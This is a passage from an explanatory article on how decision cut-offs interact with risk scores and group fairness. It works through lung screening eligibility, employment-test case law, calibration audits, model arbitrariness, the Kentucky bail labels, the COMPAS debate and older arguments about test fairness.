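| Eligible for screening | 5,654 (17%) | 4,992 (31%) |
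| Developed lung cancer | 791 | 478 |
| Developed lung cancer and were eligible | 255 | 270 |
| False negative rate | 68% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 31% |

The screening criteria required at least 30 pack-years of smoking, a measure that is not a calibrated score. They missed more than two thirds of the African Americans in the study who developed lung cancer, compared with fewer than half of the White people who did. African Americans had usually smoked less, and many developed cancer without reaching the threshold.

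In 2021 the Task Force lowered the cut-offs to 20 pack-years and 50 years of age. Modelling for the panel estimated that the share of people eligible would rise by 78% among White adults, 107% among Black adults and 112% among Hispanic adults. The ratio of the Black share to the White share would therefore rise by about 16%. Screening under the new cut-offs, which are the same for everyone, should find more cancers in every group, but it also means more scans for people who will never develop the disease.

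### The legal duty to justify a cut-off

British public bodies, including the police, have to consider equality when they make decisions like these. US employment law goes further in that an employer may have to justify the position of the cut-off, as well as the test itself, if a hiring test excludes one group much more than another.

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978, a cut-off should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency" among the workforce. An employer with few vacancies may set a higher cut-off if applicants below it would have little chance of a job anyway, but should still consider how it affects different groups.

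The leading case on how strict the duty is is *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). SEPTA, the public transport authority for the Philadelphia area, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 60% of the men and 12% of the women passed. SEPTA argued that fitter officers do the job better. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that this was not enough, because the same argument would justify almost any cut-off. SEPTA had to show that its cut-off measured the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully.

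The case went back to the trial court, which again found for SEPTA, and in 2002 the appeals court agreed. According to the evidence, 70% to 90% of people who passed the run could meet the physical standards for the job, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. SEPTA could therefore keep a cut-off that excluded most women. It had to show that the job required the cut-off, but it did not have to lower it until the gap disappeared. The decision is still open to argument, because if up to 20% of those who failed could do the job, 12 minutes was not a strict minimum for everyone.

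Federal enforcement of this duty has weakened. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, and asked for a list of rules that impose such liability so that agencies could amend or repeal them. Agencies could also amend or repeal the 1978 Guidelines, because agencies wrote them and they do not have the force of a statute.

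The underlying duty has a stronger basis in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1991 to require that a practice with unequal effects be related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An executive order cannot repeal that provision, stop rejected applicants from suing under it, or overturn *Lanning*. However, *Lanning* binds only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so an employer elsewhere may be able to defend its cut-off with less evidence.

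## What happens to people close to the cut-off

Small errors in a score matter most near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a model scores two people 0.02 too low, the one who should have scored 0.8 still gets a yes, but the one who should have scored 0.51 gets a no.

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this "threshold effect" with a lending rule based on credit scores. Under the rule, a White applicant with a score of 25 has a 50% chance of a loan and one with 24.5 has none, although their risks of default differ by only about 3%. An applicant with a score of 49.5 has the same 50% chance as the applicant with 25, who is 6.6 times as likely to default.

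Errors near the cut-off cost the institution little. If it uses the cost-minimising cut-off t, a wrong decision about a person with true probability p has an expected extra cost of

|p − t| × (c_FP + c_FN).

In the earlier lending example, the two costs add up to 6 units, so refusing an applicant whose probability of repaying is 0.01 above the cut-off costs the bank 0.06 units on average. But the applicant still loses the whole loan. A bank that counts only its own losses has little reason to correct such errors.

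### How an average hides the errors that matter

Auditors usually check calibration by grouping people into score bands, often ten. In each band, they compare the average score with the share of people who have the outcome. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of people in each band.

Suppose groups E and F each have 2,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a 20% risk of the outcome, 300 have a 51% risk, and 700 have an 80% risk. The model scores everyone correctly except the 300 people in group F with a 51% risk, who make up 15% of the group and get 0.49 instead of 0.51.

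| Cut-off 0.5 | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.003 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 26.4% | 12.9% |
| False negative rate | 21.9% | 38.7% |

An average error of only 0.003 comes with gaps of 15 percentage points in selection rates and 17 percentage points in false negative rates. If the model had instead scored F's 1,000 low-risk people at 0.18, the average error would be more than three times as large, at 0.01, but no decision would change.

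The *maximum calibration error*, which is the error in the worst band, would not reveal the problem either, because it is only 0.02 in F. An auditor has to look at the scores next to the cut-off and count the people who have them.

Wide bands make this harder when the cut-off is low. The English lung programme offers scans to people with a risk of at least 1.51%. With ten equal bands, everyone from 0 to 10% falls into the same band, so its average mixes people on both sides of the cut-off. Scores that are too low just above the cut-off could cancel out scores that are too high elsewhere in the band.

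In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compared the average with the worst band. They tested KAISEN, a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, on synthetic records of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. They grouped the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance and race, and by three pairs of characteristics, which gave 1,248 combinations of a disease and a patient group.

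The expected calibration error averaged 0.069 with bands of equal width and 0.076 with bands holding equal numbers of patients. The error in the worst band averaged 0.341, about five times as much. The average error and the worst-band error ranked the characteristics differently, with a correlation of 0.65, so an auditor who used the average alone could investigate the wrong groups.

The figure of 0.341 probably overstates how badly the models were calibrated. Half of the groups had 308 or fewer patients in the test data, an average of about 31 or fewer per band, and some bands must have had far fewer. In a band of ten patients with a true rate of 50%, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Choosing the worst of ten bands tends to select one with a large chance error. The worst band may also be far from the cut-off, where its errors change no decisions.

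For another KAISEN result, Roy and colleagues recalibrated the scores separately for patients with different types of insurance in 48 simulated runs. The average calibration error fell in 33 runs, but the error-rate gap fell in only 19 and grew in 28. Recalibration shifts scores throughout a group, but its effect on the gap depends on which patients' scores cross the cut-off.

### When another model would give a different answer

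A model's scores also depend on which people are in its training data. If a lender had used a different sample of past customers, most applicants would have slightly different scores. Suppose retraining shifts scores at random, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.5, an applicant whose score averages 0.8 would qualify under practically every model, while one whose score averages 0.51 would be rejected under about 37% of them. This can happen even if every model is well calibrated.

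In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues measured how often models disagree in this way. They split each dataset into a training set and a test set, drew 101 random samples from the training set and trained a model on each. They then applied all 101 models to the same people in the test set, and repeated the process with ten different splits.

A person's *self-consistency* is the probability that two of the models give the same answer for them. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they are evenly divided. A value of 0.7 means that about 18% of the models disagree with the rest.

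In the COMPAS data, with models that combine many decision trees, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so their result depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on.

The share of people affected can differ between groups because more members of one group are near the cut-off. In the main example, 600 people in group A have a score of 0.4 or 0.6, compared with 300 in group B. If retraining shifted scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, each new model would give about 96 people in A and 49 in B a different answer from their usual one. The share can also differ because one group's scores are less stable, perhaps because the training data include fewer of its members. If B's scores moved twice as much, the number affected in B would rise to about 139.

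Cooper and colleagues compared groups by the area between their distributions of self-consistency, which can be at most about 0.5. The area was only 0.007 between racial groups in the COMPAS data, but 0.127 between men and women in an older census dataset on income, where men's results were less consistent. A likely reason is that men's scores were closer to the cut-off. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) used a reconstruction of the same dataset and estimated that men's average probability of earning more than $50,000 was 18 percentage points higher than women's. Most people in the data earned less than $50,000, so higher scores were generally nearer to the cut-off of one half.

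Cooper and colleagues rarely found such differences between groups in their other datasets, which included credit records and more than 800,000 mortgage records from New York and Texas.

They also tried giving no answer when self-consistency was below 0.75. In the census data, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people left without an answer, but were wrong about only 8% of the rest. The gap in false negative rates fell from 6.3 percentage points to 4.1. But many people then need some other kind of decision, including almost half of the defendants in the COMPAS data.

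Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard datasets show little unfairness once researchers allow for this arbitrariness. In the COMPAS data, their simpler models had an average gap of only 2.1 percentage points in false positive rates between White and non-White defendants, even before they withheld any predictions. This is good evidence that a gap in a single model can be an accident of its training sample. However, the researchers trained these models themselves, so the result does not explain the much larger gap ProPublica found in the scores courts used.

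In simulations with 1,000 separate training samples for each setting, Rudoler and colleagues found that testing one model on more people measured that model's gap in average scores more precisely, but could also make researchers more confident of a gap that did not exist in the wider population. For gaps in decisions, their method is reliable only if few people score near the cut-off, because small errors in those people's scores change the measured gap. Rudoler and colleagues did not check whether their real datasets met this condition.

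### How risk labels affect judges

In many systems, the person who makes the final decision sees a category instead of the score. Two people whose scores differ by one point can then look very different if the cut-off falls between them, while people in the same category look the same even if their scores are many points apart.

Kentucky's courts used such a system for bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, court staff gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 based on twelve questions. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Staff told the judge the risk level but not the score. Lacking a verified means of support added one point, which was enough to move a defendant who would otherwise have scored 13 from moderate to high risk.

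In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants just below and just above each boundary, before and after the law, using about 131,000 cases. The table shows how much more often judges required no money from defendants just below the boundary.

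| Boundary | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (scores 5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high (scores 13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The law made the same recommendation on both sides of the boundary between "low" and "moderate". But after the law took effect, judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require no money from defendants labelled "low" than from nearly identical defendants labelled "moderate".

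The difference at the second boundary almost doubled once the recommendation applied on only one side. Defendants just above the boundary were also more likely to have a previous felony conviction, but this was equally true before the law. Subtracting the difference before the law from the difference afterwards leaves an effect of 6.2 points for the recommendation.

This estimate could be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright used the first boundary to estimate that judges had already consulted the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more likely for people near the boundary.

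Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a defendant they release commits a crime or misses court. Some of the evidence comes from defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, but leniency towards them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the earlier figures are imprecise. Labels may matter less where judges have more time and information than in Kentucky, where they usually decided bail in a few minutes by phone, without the defendant present.

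### When individual differences become group differences

A cut-off can treat near-identical people differently without creating a gap between groups. If the model had scored the middle 300 people 0.02 too low in both E and F, a total of 600 people would have been rejected instead of selected, but the selection rate would have been 35% in each group. The gap arose because the error affected only one group.

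Random errors can also change the gap, even if they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. In group B, 250 people have a score of 0.4 and only 50 have 0.6, so random errors move more people above the cut-off of 0.5 than below it. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, B's selection rate would rise from 10% to about 13%. In group A, equal numbers would cross in each direction, so its rate would stay at 50%. The gap would narrow, even though decisions in both groups would be more arbitrary.

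A gap can also arise when decision-makers respond differently to the same label depending on a person's group. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), the recommendation increased leniency by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. These estimates cover all defendants with low or moderate scores, not only those near a boundary. The main results of the 2025 version don't include estimates by race.

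Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

The cut-off itself also contributed to the racial gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average and so fewer of them qualified for the recommendation. If the cut-off had decided every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so most of it came from how judges used their discretion.

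## Whether unequal error rates show unfair treatment

A gap in error rates can come from the scores, the cut-off or the people who act on the result, so it does not prove that anyone has treated a group unfairly. The central question in the dispute over COMPAS has been whether such a gap is even a sign of unfairness.

### What each side showed about COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County whom COMPAS had scored before trial. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe wrote in its user guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

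| Cut-off at a score of 5 | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| of whom scored 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| of whom scored 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity was starker when only high scores counted. On that count, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. The ratio between the two rates rose from about two to about three, but the gap fell from 21 percentage points to 11.

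Northpointe's main defence was that people with the same label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), using all three risk categories. Among defendants labelled low risk, 29% of White defendants and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The rates were 53% and 56% for those labelled medium risk, and 73% and 75% for those labelled high risk. They attributed the difference in base rates to the behaviour of defendants and of the justice system, not to the test. They also objected that Northpointe designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. This objection is fair, but it applies as much to Broward County's use of the scores as to ProPublica's analysis.

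In one of its replies, ProPublica wrongly concluded that White defendants who scored 5 or more were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants who did. Its own table shows that 63% of Black defendants with such scores reoffended, compared with 59% of White defendants. ProPublica had calculated that a score of 5 or more multiplied the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for White defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants, but Black defendants started from higher odds.

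A stronger reply is that Black defendants were 45% more likely to score 5 or more than White defendants of the same age and sex with similar charges, the same number of prior offences and the same later record of reoffending. However, this comparison leaves out juvenile offences. If these help predict reoffending and are more common in one group's records, even an accurate score would show such a gap.

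The data also contain an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some people who reoffended but had less than two years of follow-up. This made reoffending look more common than it was. It raised the positive predictive values, Northpointe's preferred measure, but had little effect on the error rates, ProPublica's preferred measure, because those are calculated separately for people with and without a new arrest.

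As Chouldechova showed, both sides were right about their main facts. What remained was a moral disagreement about which fact mattered.

### The argument from error rates

Loi and Heitz point out that ProPublica never clearly explained why unequal error rates should count as discrimination. The argument it needed would go roughly like this:

1. People with the same outcome should face the same chance of a wrong decision, whichever group they belong to.
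2. A group's error rates measure that chance for its members.
3. The error rates differ between groups.
4. The rule is therefore unfair to one of the groups.

The argument is most persuasive from the defendant's side. In a follow-up article, ProPublica quoted an expert who thought a score might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

The COMPAS data show that error rates differ between groups, but it is much less clear that an error rate measures any particular person's chance of being misclassified.

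### What an error rate averages over

A false positive rate averages over everyone in a group who does not have the outcome, including people too far below the cut-off to be considered for a yes. Error rates can therefore differ between groups even if everyone near the cut-off gets the same treatment. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start to enforce laws against minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. The people they charge have a low risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, because there are more defendants who do not go on to commit violence but no more wrongful detentions. The measure improves even though the new policy has arguably harmed Black people.

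The effect can be large. Suppose 4,000 people with a score of 0.2 join group A in the main example. Of these, 800 have the outcome and 3,200 do not. All 4,000 get a no because their score is below the cut-off of 0.5.

| Cut-off 0.5 | Group A | Group A with 4,000 more people | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 160 / 500 = 32% | 160 / 3,700 = 4.3% | 4.3% |
| False negative rate | 160 / 500 = 32% | 960 / 1,300 = 73.8% | 76.7% |

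Both gaps have almost disappeared, although nobody who was already in group A gets a different decision.

The institution chooses by score, not at random, so the higher error rate in A reflects the share of its people without the outcome who have high scores. A defender of error rates could answer that 32% is still the chance that a randomly chosen member of A without the outcome would get a yes. But the rate does not show whether these people score high because they resemble people who do have the outcome or because someone has kept biased records about them.

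Unequal error rates are ambiguous evidence of discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a group may have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower cut-off, which would be discrimination, or because it has a higher base rate.

### The case for one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that, for fairness, the least risky person a court detains should be equally risky in every group. A single cut-off on accurate scores meets this standard. It also lets the court detain fewer people than any other rule that prevents the same amount of crime.

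They add that the harms and benefits of detention often fall within the same community. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so detaining a dangerous person mainly protects people close to that person. If each kind of mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects, the cut-off that is best for society as a whole is also best for each community.

Corbett-Davies and Goel draw their evidence from a model of violent reoffending that they trained on the Broward County data. They assume that 25% is the right cut-off, meaning that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to use cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. (The printed text swaps these numbers, but its conclusion that White defendants would face too strict a standard makes sense only if theirs is 17%.)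 A court would then detain a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. They conclude that both groups would be worse off, because more low-risk White defendants would be in jail and Black communities would suffer more violent crime.

Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the criticism to college admissions in a longer 2023 version, written with three more researchers. They show that following popular fairness criteria could produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen by a policy designed to promote diversity and preparation.

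They also concede that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, which could justify different cut-offs, and that a lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by applying different standards to different groups. They acknowledge that records can be biased, since minority drug offenders are more likely to be arrested than White ones. They therefore used arrests for violence, where the racial mix of those arrested is close to the mix of offenders that victims report. They accept that past discrimination helped cause the remaining differences in reoffending, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring those differences accurately.

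The standard is also difficult to check. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures the share of people who receive a different decision than they would under a single cut-off on their true probability. In simulations and in data on income and medical expenses, training models to satisfy group criteria tended to increase this share. But calculating the share requires an objective record of outcomes for a representative sample, including people the institution turned down. A court cannot observe whether someone it detained would have committed a crime if released.

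Kasy (2024) makes a more basic objection in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*. He argues that most definitions of bias take the decision-maker's interests as the standard and count only departures from profit maximisation as bias. The bank in the earlier lending example would lower its cut-off from 0.83 to 0.63 if it counted its customers' losses. Either cut-off treats applicants with equal scores alike, but the higher one refuses many people whose loans would do more good than harm. Kasy would judge a system by how its decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them.

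### Coins, rooms and people

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden tests the criteria on an imagined case with no unfairness in it. Each person receives a coin and enters one of two rooms, both at random. Every coin has a label giving its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could predict better, and this one does not use the room.

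Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, 10 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
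| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. Since the algorithm is plainly fair, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. The rooms have equal base rates, so a fair algorithm can violate these criteria even when the groups have the outcome equally often.

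This is a strong argument against treating equal error rates as part of the definition of fairness, because a single counterexample defeats a definition. It is less useful as a guide to real cases. If these 40 people were divided at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of getting exactly this group in room A would be about 1 in 138 billion. With thousands of people in each room, a random division would leave almost no gap in error rates. When large groups have very different error rates, something other than luck has separated them. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, are bases of historical oppression and influence the facts used in a prediction.

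In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply that a coin's label describes that coin, while a defendant's score describes how often *other* people with similar records reoffended. Using the score therefore means judging one person by the behaviour of others. This raises questions of fairness that labelled coins do not, so a fairness criterion that is unnecessary for coins might be necessary for people.

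Hedden partly anticipates this reply. He also imagines taking a real prediction, such as one about loan defaults, and assigning the people to rooms at random. The scores now depend on other people's behaviour, but the algorithm still isn't unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. It is therefore hard to insist that fairness requires equal error rates for every prediction about people. The reply is more convincing if it is limited to groups, such as races, whose members society has treated differently.

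*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* doubts even calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. It argues that in ordinary hiring we do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and that we should not hold algorithms to a different standard. On this view, it may be acceptable to adjust an algorithm's results to reduce a gap in false positive rates.

### Would belonging to the other group have helped?

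In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates give nobody grounds to complain about how their group was treated. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course, in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
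| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, gets a B for a paper that deserved an A. He complains that this mistake was four times as likely in his section as in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If being in the other section would not have helped him, the gap does not give him what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls a comparative complaint, one about how the teacher treated his group. He can still object that his own grade is wrong.

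Long's numbers do not quite describe equal treatment. In section 2, the teacher correctly gives a B to 16 of the 20 papers that deserve one. The other 4 must get an A, so 4 of the 10 As in section 2 are wrong, compared with 2 of the 20 in section 1. A B is equally reliable in both sections but an A is not, so the grades are not calibrated within groups. The argument does not depend on this mistake, because groups A and B in the main example have fully calibrated scores, and a person with a score of 0.6 would get a yes in either group.

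A more serious difficulty is that a person's group can affect the evidence used to score him. Moving Filbert to section 1 leaves his paper unchanged, but if a Black defendant had been White, police might have stopped him less often, and he might have had fewer recorded arrests and a lower score. He may therefore have good reason to wish he had been in the other group. But his complaint would be about how the police created his record, and it would remain even if the error rates were equal.

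Long also considers a case where a high score brings a benefit, in which a city gives money to people at high risk of arrest. Because Black residents have a higher base rate, the city would have to set a higher cut-off for them to equalise false positive rates. It would then refuse money to some Black residents while giving it to White residents with the same risk. Long thinks people find equal false positive rates attractive in the COMPAS case because the rule happens to help the disadvantaged group there.

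He suggests that the intuition comes from cases without uncertainty. If an organiser knows that 150 people are all suitable for a trip but has to leave out 30, each should have the same 20% chance of missing it. A court doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble, so it cannot hold a lottery among them.

Long still thinks false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further wrong detention may do more damage to families and neighbourhoods. That extra harm, rather than the unequal rates themselves, would justify a higher cut-off for the community.

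### Error rates as evidence

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also defends error rates as a measure of fairness, but on different grounds. She argues that predictive parity bears on what we should believe about a person, while fairness is usually about how we should act. She prefers to measure the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, Black defendants received 1.5 wrong high-risk labels for every wrong low-risk label, while White defendants received only 0.76.

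A difference like this could mean that someone has been cautious with one group and lenient with the other, but it could also arise without bias. With a cut-off of 0.5 in the main example, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.13 in group B, even though the rule gives the two kinds of mistake the same weight in both groups. Hellman allows for this in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* by treating unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself.

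She also argues that more accurate algorithms would reduce the problem, and that designers avoid some improvements because they wrongly believe the law forbids every use of race. Elzayn and Goldin's identity only partly supports the first point, because better accuracy does not necessarily narrow every gap.

Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, applies this approach to statistical criteria in general. Every proposal that treats one of these criteria as necessary or sufficient for fairness faces counterexamples, but violating a criterion can still be evidence that something is wrong. Hedden accepts this too, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

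The strength of the evidence depends on how often a fair system would produce the same gap. Suppose that, with base rates as different as those in Broward County, 90% of fair systems and 95% of unfair ones would have a false positive gap of at least 10 points. Someone who initially thought fairness and unfairness equally likely should put the chance of unfairness at only about 51% after seeing such a gap. The gap is much better evidence if the groups have similar base rates and spreads of scores, or if it is far larger than their base rates and spreads would lead us to expect.

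*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and that assessing the harm requires looking at the organisation that uses the algorithm and the politics around it. The Kentucky bail study supports this, since most of the racial gap there came from judges' discretion and not from the cut-off. But organisations often let a cut-off decide, as the lung screening programme does for eligibility, and in those cases error rates are much more closely linked to what happens to people.

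### The same argument in the 1960s and 1970s

Psychologists had a very similar dispute about college admissions and employment tests. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts too high or too low a result for members of a group. She compared the grades of Black and White students at three integrated colleges with the grades their test scores predicted. At two, she found no significant difference between the groups. At the third, Black students earned lower grades than the test predicted.

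Cleary's criterion resembles calibration because it requires the same score to predict the same result in every group. It became the basis of later professional testing standards, which Flores and colleagues used to defend COMPAS.

In 1971, Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still be unfair to the lower-scoring group if everyone faced the same cut-off. Suppose scores and job performance are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 in each group, and a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If one group's average score is a standard deviation lower, its average performance will be only half a standard deviation lower. An employer who sets the cut-off at the higher-scoring group's average will hire 50% of that group and 16% of the other. Yet 31% of the lower-scoring group would perform at least as well as the average member of the higher-scoring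 group.

Thorndike proposed that each group's selection rate should be proportional to the share of its members who would succeed. In the main example, a cut-off of 0.5 selects 500 people from A, where 500 have the outcome, and 100 from B, where 300 do. If a yes is a job offer and the outcome is success, this is unfair to B under Thorndike's rule. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which is equivalent to requiring equal false negative rates.

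By 1976, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt had noticed that definitions of this kind "almost invariably conflict" with Cleary's. Long quotes the remark as evidence that participants in the recent debate had repeated an older one without knowing it.

The same year, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick showed that rules like Thorndike's and Cole's are also internally inconsistent. If it is fair to select people in proportion to those who would succeed, it should also be fair to reject people in proportion to those who would fail. But the two versions usually give different results. Suppose an employer has 400 jobs for the 2,000 people in A and B.

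| How the employer fills 400 jobs | Jobs for A | Jobs for B |
|---|---|---|
| Selections in proportion to those who would succeed | 250 | 150 |
| Rejections in proportion to those who would fail | 333 | 67 |
| Highest scores first, with a lottery for ties | 329 | 71 |

The first two rows agree only if the number of jobs equals the number of people who would succeed, which is 800 here. Cole's rule has the same difficulty, because giving equal chances to those who would succeed generally means giving unequal chances to those who would fail. Long makes a similar complaint, asking why false positive rates should matter more than false negative rates.

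Petersen and Novick recommended that institutions state how good or bad each result would be and then choose the rule with the best expected value. That rule uses a single cut-off if the values are the same for everyone, and different cut-offs if they are not.

### What each position has to assume

Everyone in this dispute relies on the recorded outcome. Suppose that, because of biased policing, one in six of group A's recorded outcomes should never have been recorded, while B's records are correct. A score of 0.6 then means a real risk of 50% in A but 60% in B, so a single cut-off holds A to a stricter standard. A's measured error rates are also wrong, since its real false positive rate is 37%, not 32%. Someone with only the arrest records couldn't detect this from calibration or error rates. Hedden and Long avoid the problem by using examples in which the truth is clear, with labelled coins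 and papers that definitely deserve a grade of A or B.

Supporters of one cut-off also have to assume that each kind of mistake does the same harm in every group. If 25% is the right cut-off when these harms are equal, the Broward County cut-off of 31% for Black defendants would be right if detaining them did about 24% more harm, and the 17% cut-off for White defendants would be right if detaining them did about a third less. Someone who wants equal false positive rates could defend these cut-offs by showing that the harms differ this much. Without such evidence, the cut-offs depend on how each group's scores are distributed, and a change in whom the police arrest would alter them even if the harm of detention stayed the same.

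The sides disagree most about why base rates are unequal. Corbett-Davies and Goel can accept that injustice caused the difference, as long as the scores are accurate and a more lenient cut-off would not repair the damage. Hedden would often rather address the cause directly, such as through criminal justice reform, reparations or tax changes, though he leaves room for different cut-offs. Those who see unequal error rates as unfair in themselves have to explain why the institution making the decision should correct for an injustice it may not have caused. Their case is strongest when the institution helped cause the injustice, as when a court relies on arrest records that its own justice system has made unequal.

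## How to audit a system that applies a cut-off

If an error-rate gap is only evidence of a problem, an auditor who finds one still has to work out its cause. The auditor can't do this from the error rates alone, because groups with identical error rates can have very different scores.

### What to record, and in what order

The auditor should begin with the cut-off in use and the reason for it. The gap between groups at any other cut-off may be much larger or smaller than the one people face, as the police face-search tests showed. The reason matters because the auditor can check it. If a bank uses 0.83 because a default costs it five times as much as losing a good customer, the auditor can examine those costs, which isn't possible if the bank just kept the setting its software came with. Comparing decisions with scores shows whether staff follow the cut-off and whether they make more exceptions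 for one group, but not whether the scores are accurate.

Next, auditors should count the four possible results in each group and calculate the selection rate, both error rates and both predictive values. They should publish the counts too, since a false positive rate of 20% could mean 2 people out of 10 or 2,000 out of 10,000. These figures show how the errors differ between groups, but they don't explain what causes the differences.

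Suppose an institution applies a cut-off of 0.7 to four groups of 1,000 people. C and D are the groups from the earlier example about spread, and G and H are new. In each group, half the people have one score and half have another.

| Cut-off 0.7 | C | D | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
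| False omission rate | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| The two scores | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| Share with the outcome at each score | 20% and 80% | 40% and 60% | 0% and 60% | 20% and 80% |

Nobody in D, G or H gets a yes, so all three differ from C by the same amounts in selection and error rates. D and H also have the same false omission rate, so they are identical on every measure that uses only decisions and outcomes. The auditor therefore also has to report base rates and score distributions, and check how often people with each score have the outcome.

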